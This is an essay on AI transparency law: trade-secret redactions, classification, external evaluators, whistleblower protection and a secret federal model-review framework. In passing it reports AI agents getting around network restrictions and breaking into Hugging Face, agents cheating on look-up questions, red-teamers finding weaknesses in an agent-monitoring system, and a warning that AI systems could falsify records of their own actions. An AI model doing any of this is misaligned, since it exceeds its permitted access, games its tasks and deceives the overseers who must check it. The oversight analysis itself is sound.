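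Genuine trade secrets can also be important for safety. Hattingh imagines a developer that invents a very efficient safety test, which any rival could copy if it knew the basic idea. The developer could lawfully redact the whole procedure, leaving the public unable to judge whether the test was any good. Developers can also claim trade secrecy too broadly, since it may cover research ideas, knowledge of what doesn't work, or even the fact that a company has achieved a certain capability. Hattingh points out that courts often decide whether something is a trade secret only when someone sues, so without a way to contest redactions, developers can withhold information even when their claim is weak.

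Hattingh also worries that generous exceptions will be hard to withdraw. Under the *Monsanto* ruling, a state that leads companies to expect secrecy may have to pay them if it later forces disclosure. In 2002, a federal appeals court struck down a law that would have let a state publish the ingredients of tobacco products. The court found that the companies could reasonably expect secrecy, even though nobody had explicitly promised it, because American law had traditionally allowed such secrecy.

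Hattingh's main remedy is a public-interest exception. A developer could not redact information as a trade secret if the public needed it in order to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. The developer could still redact it for another reason, such as public safety. Hattingh also wants the state to be able to contest redactions.

The best reply is that SB 53 already limits trade secrecy, because its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk has no exception for trade secrets. If a developer's redactions left readers with a materially false picture of that risk, the developer could be liable even if each redaction was justified on its own. A broad public-interest exception could also backfire. Developers have considerable freedom over what goes into a safety plan, as Hattingh acknowledges, so a developer that feared having to reveal a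 valuable method could leave it out of the plan. A court also could not undo a disclosure that was wrongly forced.

The reply is fairly strong against redactions that mislead, but weaker against redactions that leave readers knowing too little to form a view. A plan with many honest gaps may contain no misleading statements. The risk of stretching is also real, since Anthropic withheld most of the evidence METR found most informative about Anthropic's research speed. Anthropic wasn't cutting that evidence from a document SB 53 requires, so the example shows how much a developer may consider commercially sensitive, not how courts would apply the law.

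The classification test would let developers keep training methods secret for competitive reasons, but not what a model did. This limit would be more predictable than a general appeal to the public interest, but it deals less well with Hattingh's example. The developer would have to publish the result of its safety test, but perhaps not enough of the method for others to judge whether to trust it. A developer that relies on a secret test to call its model safe should at least have to publish what the test measures and how often it is wrong.

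### The wiki incident under each law

Unlike the test for developers, none of these laws clearly required OpenAI to publish the main facts of the wiki incident.

SB 53 could require OpenAI to report the incident only as a case of a model deceiving its developer. The agents got around OpenAI's network restrictions, but it isn't clear that they deceived OpenAI, or that cheating on look-up questions showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If the law did require a report and OpenAI discovered the incident on 21 June, the report was due by 6 July. Such reports are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed one.

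The RAISE Act, which wasn't yet in force, defines a critical safety incident the same way. Its 72-hour deadline would have forced OpenAI to decide sooner, but not necessarily to report anything.

OpenAI had signed the EU code, and in May it published a framework (OpenAI, 2026) explaining how its practices, including incident response, fit the code and SB 53. But The Next Web concluded that the wiki incident didn't clearly fit the code's categories, since it was neither an obvious security breach nor a cause of serious harm. Even if OpenAI had been required to report it, the report would have gone to the authorities rather than the public.

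The securities rule didn't apply because OpenAI was privately held. A listed company could probably have stayed silent too, since the posts cost investors nothing. The bad press might have mattered to investors, but it came only after outside researchers found the posts.

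## Who could check a developer's claim that disclosure would do harm?

External evaluators are probably the best people to check a developer's claim that disclosure would do harm, but only if the developer can't veto what they publish and someone with legal power can make it hand over the documents. Everyone else who might do the job lacks something important:

| | Access | Independence | Expertise | Power to publish | Risk of leaks |
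|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | Very good, at least within their own teams | Low, because the developer pays them | High | Very little, because of confidentiality agreements | Adds little, since they already know the secrets |
| External evaluators | Whatever the developer allows | Mixed, because the developer usually chooses them | High | Depends on the contract | Moderate, since they may later work with rivals |
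| A regulator | Broad, if a law compels disclosure | Independent of the developer, but not always of politicians | Varies | Depends on the law | Moderate |
| A judge | Only documents in a lawsuit | High | Usually low | Can order release | Low |
| An appeals panel | The full text of disputed items | High, if members have no stake | High, if well chosen | Can order release, if a law says so | Low |

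### How the government checks itself

Under Obama's order, people with authorized access to information are "encouraged and expected" to challenge its classification if they think it is improper. Their agency must protect them from retribution and offer a review by an impartial official or panel. If they lose, they can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, which Clinton created in 1995.

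The panel's members are senior officials from the Departments of State, Defense and Justice, the National Archives, the office that oversees the intelligence agencies, and the National Security Advisor's staff. The CIA can add a temporary member when a case involves its information. The Congressional Research Service explains that the panel also hears appeals from members of the public when an agency has refused their request to declassify something.

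According to ISOO's yearly figures, in most of those public appeals the panel has released at least part of what the agency wanted to keep secret. So officials from other agencies, reading the same pages, often disagree with the agency about the harm. This doesn't show that most secrets are unjustified, because people choose which refusals to appeal and many of the documents are decades old.

The panel has two weaknesses that a similar panel for AI should avoid. A challenger must complete the agency's own procedures before appealing to the panel, which would be far too slow for an AI incident. An agency head who loses can appeal to the President, and the information stays secret during that appeal.

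Anyone with lawful access to the full text of an AI developer's report, including external evaluators, could have the right to challenge its redactions. The panel would be harder to copy. The State Department doesn't compete with the Pentagon for customers, so its officials can read the Pentagon's files without gaining a commercial advantage. Engineers from OpenAI and Google would understand a redacted passage in an Anthropic report better than almost anyone, but Anthropic also has the most reason to keep it from them. A panel of academics, retired engineers and security specialists who own no shares in any developer would be safer, though there may not be many such people.

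Under the order, officials who knowingly, willfully or negligently classify information in violation of it can also be reprimanded, suspended without pay, dismissed or stripped of their power to classify. An agency must take that power away from anyone who shows "reckless disregard or a pattern of error". But Leonard said he had never seen anyone punished for needless classification.

The sanction most worth copying is the loss of the power to classify. A developer that repeatedly lost challenges could lose the right to redact its own reports and would then need the panel's approval for each redaction. A pattern of rejected claims would be enough to trigger this, without proof that the developer had been trying to hide embarrassing information.

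### What may evaluators publish?

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said external evaluators should have the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence". Both companies were offering to let evaluators work inside their offices, and a letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton listed conditions in response, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

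The companies were less generous in private negotiations. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 13 October 2026) cites two people familiar with the talks, who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working on site would take trade secrets to rivals. One of the two people said the measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at more than one company at a time.

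*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) gives more of the timeline and the companies' replies. Both companies had wanted strict control until at least 5 October. According to one source, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October.

Anthropic told Reuters that the account didn't fit all of its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their own methods, findings and what they publish, but that it keeps the right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It usually removes confidential details, and evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

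Anthropic's reason for requiring its approval of new firms' reports is weak. A firm that doesn't yet understand the models may well make mistakes, but Anthropic could point these out before publication, or publish a reply, without the power to stop the report. The policy also gives Anthropic the most control over new firms, which have the least standing to resist it.

OpenAI's position is better, though it depends on who decides what is confidential. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. If OpenAI makes the final decision about such passages, readers will know that something large is missing but not whether it was reassuring. The contract should at least let evaluators say whether the missing evidence is reassuring, as METR did when it reported that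 withheld examples made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker.

The fear of leaks is reasonable. Evaluators who learn a training method will still know it after the evaluation ends, and hackers target evaluators. METR's *Updates* mention two security incidents at METR earlier in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed its public-facing systems. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information.

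But a ban on working at two companies would make it harder for evaluators to check claims of trade secrecy. An evaluator who has worked inside several companies can tell when a supposed trade secret is something all of them already do, while one who knows only Anthropic would have to take Anthropic's word for it. A delay between assignments, or separate teams within the same organization, might reduce the risk of leaks without losing all of that knowledge. Having company employees watch evaluators at work could also discourage staff from speaking frankly to them.

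An evaluator picked by the developer also has a reason not to dispute redactions if it wants to be hired again. Stan notes that Anthropic named Faculty, the AI arm of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first on-site evaluator.

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people consider AI a threat to humanity's survival. An evaluator with these ties might be too ready to publish something alarming. That would make it a useful counterweight to a developer, but perhaps a poor judge of how much publication would harm the developer.

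According to an opinion article in Fortune (2026), a bill in Congress called the FRONTIER Act would create licensed "Independent Verification Organizations". The article compares them to the auditors who check public companies' accounts. Licensing could keep out firms that are unqualified or too close to a developer. Licensing alone wouldn't settle who may publish what, so the license would need to guarantee the right to publish.

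### Investigating incidents from outside

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, METR published a proposal on how independent researchers could investigate such cases. According to the summary in METR's updates, the proposal set out the questions a thorough investigation should answer, the access investigators might need, and how they should share their findings. Such an investigator could check a claim of harm much better than someone who reads only the company's report, because the investigator would also know what the company had left out.

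METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in that August. In October, METR announced that one employee from each organization had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and had found several new weaknesses. METR had run a similar exercise at Anthropic in March. So developers are willing to let outsiders look for problems that could embarrass them.

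But they still do so one project at a time. In its updates up to 5 November, METR had not reported any standing agreement that would let it investigate every serious incident at a company. A developer can therefore invite investigators to study a well-known incident but not the others. The wiki incident, for example, was outside the scope of the August investigation.

METR also warned in October that AI systems could cover up their own misbehavior. If agents delete or falsify the records of what they did, a developer might honestly but wrongly tell an investigator that nothing else had happened. METR wants companies to protect the tools that record agents' behavior as carefully as their most critical security systems.

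### What can employees reveal?

Employees are the only people in the table who would notice a missing incident without anyone showing them a file. They also have the most to lose. California's SB 53 protects some of them. A frontier developer may not punish staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to report either of these:

- the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk
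- the developer has broken SB 53

The employee may report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. A developer can't use a contract to prevent such reports. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and update the employee monthly on the company's response.

SB 53 sets such a high threshold for catastrophic risk that this protection leaves out a great deal. An OpenAI engineer who thought the company should have announced the wiki incident would have had trouble fitting that complaint into either category. This part of the law wouldn't cover a salesperson who came across the same evidence, although California protects employees more generally when they report suspected lawbreaking to the authorities.

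Federal whistleblower protection depends mostly on what an employee reports. Securities law protects employees who tell the SEC that a company is deceiving investors, and the trade secret immunity described earlier covers confidential reports of suspected violations of law. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect people who report dangers from AI even if no law has been broken. Without such a law, an employee who reports a danger to a federal office may have no protection unless the danger also involves a violation of law.

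None of these protections gives employees a general right to tell the public. A confidentiality agreement can still stop an engineer from giving a newspaper a memo that shows only that managers ignored a warning, even if publishing it would do no harm. In a 2024 open letter reported by Computer Weekly, current and former AI company employees accepted that staff should first use an anonymous process that reached the company's board, regulators and an independent organization with relevant expertise. Until such a process existed, they wanted to keep "their freedom to report their concerns to the public".

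SB 53 provides part of that process, but it doesn't require developers to let staff report to an independent expert organization. That requirement would help because an attorney general's office may not know whether a training detail is a valuable secret or common knowledge. The employee wouldn't have to decide alone what was safe to publish, and the company would have less reason to fear that a sincere but mistaken employee would reveal its methods.

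### Reading the full text in private

In a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act, a judge can check a claim of harm by reading the document in private, without showing it to the person who wants it. Judges often begin with a Vaughn index, a list in which the agency describes each record it is withholding and gives its legal grounds. If the index is too vague, the judge can ask for the record itself.

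This only partly solves the problem that nobody can argue properly about a document they haven't seen. The requester still can't rebut the agency's explanation to the judge of why a dull sentence is dangerous. The judge may also know very little about the subject and, as in the earlier cases, usually defers to the government. In a dispute over an AI developer's training method, a judge would probably need an independent expert who could read the same pages and answer the developer's arguments.

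Courts are also slow, and someone has to sue first. A regulator could routinely read every safety report in full. SB 53 already requires developers to keep unredacted copies for five years, so a regulator would mainly need the power to demand them and to order publication when a claim of harm failed. It could hire specialists, compare redactions across companies, and ask for missing evidence. The developer should be able to appeal to a judge before publication, because a court can't undo the disclosure of a trade secret.

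A regulator may answer to politicians who want something hidden. The federal government's main AI testing office is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a nominally independent part of the Commerce Department. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the center's staff were reporting informally to a White House office by November, which raised concerns about the center's independence. A White House that has praised or quarreled with a company could have its own view of which test results the public should see.

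### The secret framework for testing models

The Trump administration's review of frontier models is a good test of what happens when the checker also wants secrecy. In a June 2026 executive order, the administration directed the National Security Agency to work with other agencies to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for measuring how well AI models can hack, as quoted in Just Security. The agency uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before release. Under the order, this is voluntary, though Lawfare describes a worry that it could become a licensing system.

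Officials finished the framework for these reviews by their deadline of 1 August. Two days later, *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the tests and thresholds were classified. The framework itself was not classified, but on 4 August officials told a handful of companies that it would stay private. The White House didn't respond when Semafor asked why. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

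More than two dozen organizations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, asked in September for the release of the White House AI framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). They argued that the government has a basic responsibility to share the terms on which it reviews models, and that secrecy could entrench the largest companies. Smaller developers and those that publish their models' weights had mostly been left out of the briefings.

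Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. It describes the case in Allen (2026), *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. It later narrowed its request. On 30 October, the government replied that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The government said it couldn't separate out even one harmless portion.

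One of the records is the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government withheld it partly under the exemption for classified information, although Constantin had described it as unclassified in August. Perhaps that description was wrong, or perhaps officials classified the document later. Obama's order lets them classify something after a member of the public has requested it, but only one document at a time and under a senior official's direction. In its letter, the government also said that disclosure could cause "grave damage" to national security. That phrase matches neither the definition of Secret ("serious damage") nor that of Top Secret ("exceptionally grave damage"). This may just be loose drafting, but a judge could reasonably ask about it.

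The best argument for secrecy is that a published framework would show an adversary what the government checks and what it misses. The White House had not made this argument publicly when The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* raised it. The article replies that the government could publish who conducts the reviews, and on what timetable, without publishing the tests. Tech Policy Press similarly suggests keeping the hacking tests classified while publishing a measure of computing power or ability, so that developers know whether their models will face review.

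This reply is persuasive. It removes the dangerous part and leaves the rest, as the fifth step of the test for developers would require. A secret threshold also makes it hard for a small company to know whether the rules apply to it. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers among the things the public didn't know.

A columnist at Semafor offered a less sinister explanation, that the government isn't hiding much because nobody yet has a good method for certifying that a model is safe. If so, the secrecy is harder to defend, because publishing a thin framework would mainly reveal that it is thin and would give an adversary little help. Still, nobody outside the government can tell whether this explanation is right, and Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's claims.

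The government also withheld a draft executive order that it identified as the record covering the framework's legal authority. It relied on the exemption for internal deliberations, legal advice and the President's communications. The purpose ban limits only classification, so it doesn't apply to that exemption.

### When a developer's information becomes classified

Because officials can classify only what the government owns, controls or had produced, a developer's private test results are normally out of their reach. Such information could come within reach in several ways:

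- The government tests a model itself. The National Security Agency's assessment of a model's hacking ability is the government's own information, even though it describes a company's product.
- A developer does work for the government under contract. If a contractor produces something it believes should be classified, Obama's order requires it to protect the information and send it to the right agency, which has 30 days to decide.
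- A developer gives the government its own information. The government then controls at least its copy, although it is less clear that officials could stop the company from publishing the original.

The records in the Protect Democracy case suggest that the last of these may already have happened. Twenty-eight of them are messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" may use a covered model before its release. The government says it drew the names from confidential customer lists submitted to it for national security purposes, and it withheld the messages partly as classified information. It may have a good reason, since a list of organizations with early access to a model that finds software flaws could help hackers choose targets.

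Once information is classified, the purpose ban applies to it directly. Officials may not classify a test result to spare a company embarrassment, because the ban covers embarrassment to any "organization". They also may not keep the terms of a review secret to give large developers an advantage over small ones, since that would restrain competition. The order also forbids classifying basic scientific research that isn't clearly related to national security, which should protect some work on how models behave.

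Even so, the public could end up knowing less. A developer might no longer be free to publish the government's finding about its model, and evaluators would need security clearances to read it. An employee who leaks defense secrets risks prosecution under the Espionage Act, whereas one who leaks a trade secret mainly risks a lawsuit, though prosecution is possible.

Classification could also help a developer hide embarrassing information without anyone breaking the rule. Suppose a company finds that its model can break into a common type of power-station controller, and that its managers had ignored an early warning about this. It gives the whole file to the government. An official who cares only about protecting power stations classifies the file, and the company then says it can't discuss the matter. The ban applies only to the official's motive, which was proper.

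A decision to withhold information may face fewer outside checks if only Washington reviews frontier models. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing, which prompted fears that reviews would be left to Washington. A foreign government has its own secrets, but it has little reason to protect an American company or the American officials who approved its model.

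Congress could close much of this gap by making a developer's duty to publish apply regardless of what it tells the government. The company in the example would still have to disclose that managers had ignored a warning about a dangerous ability, unless an official classified that fact and could describe the damage its release would do. The official would then need one justification for hiding the warning and another for hiding the flaw in the controller.
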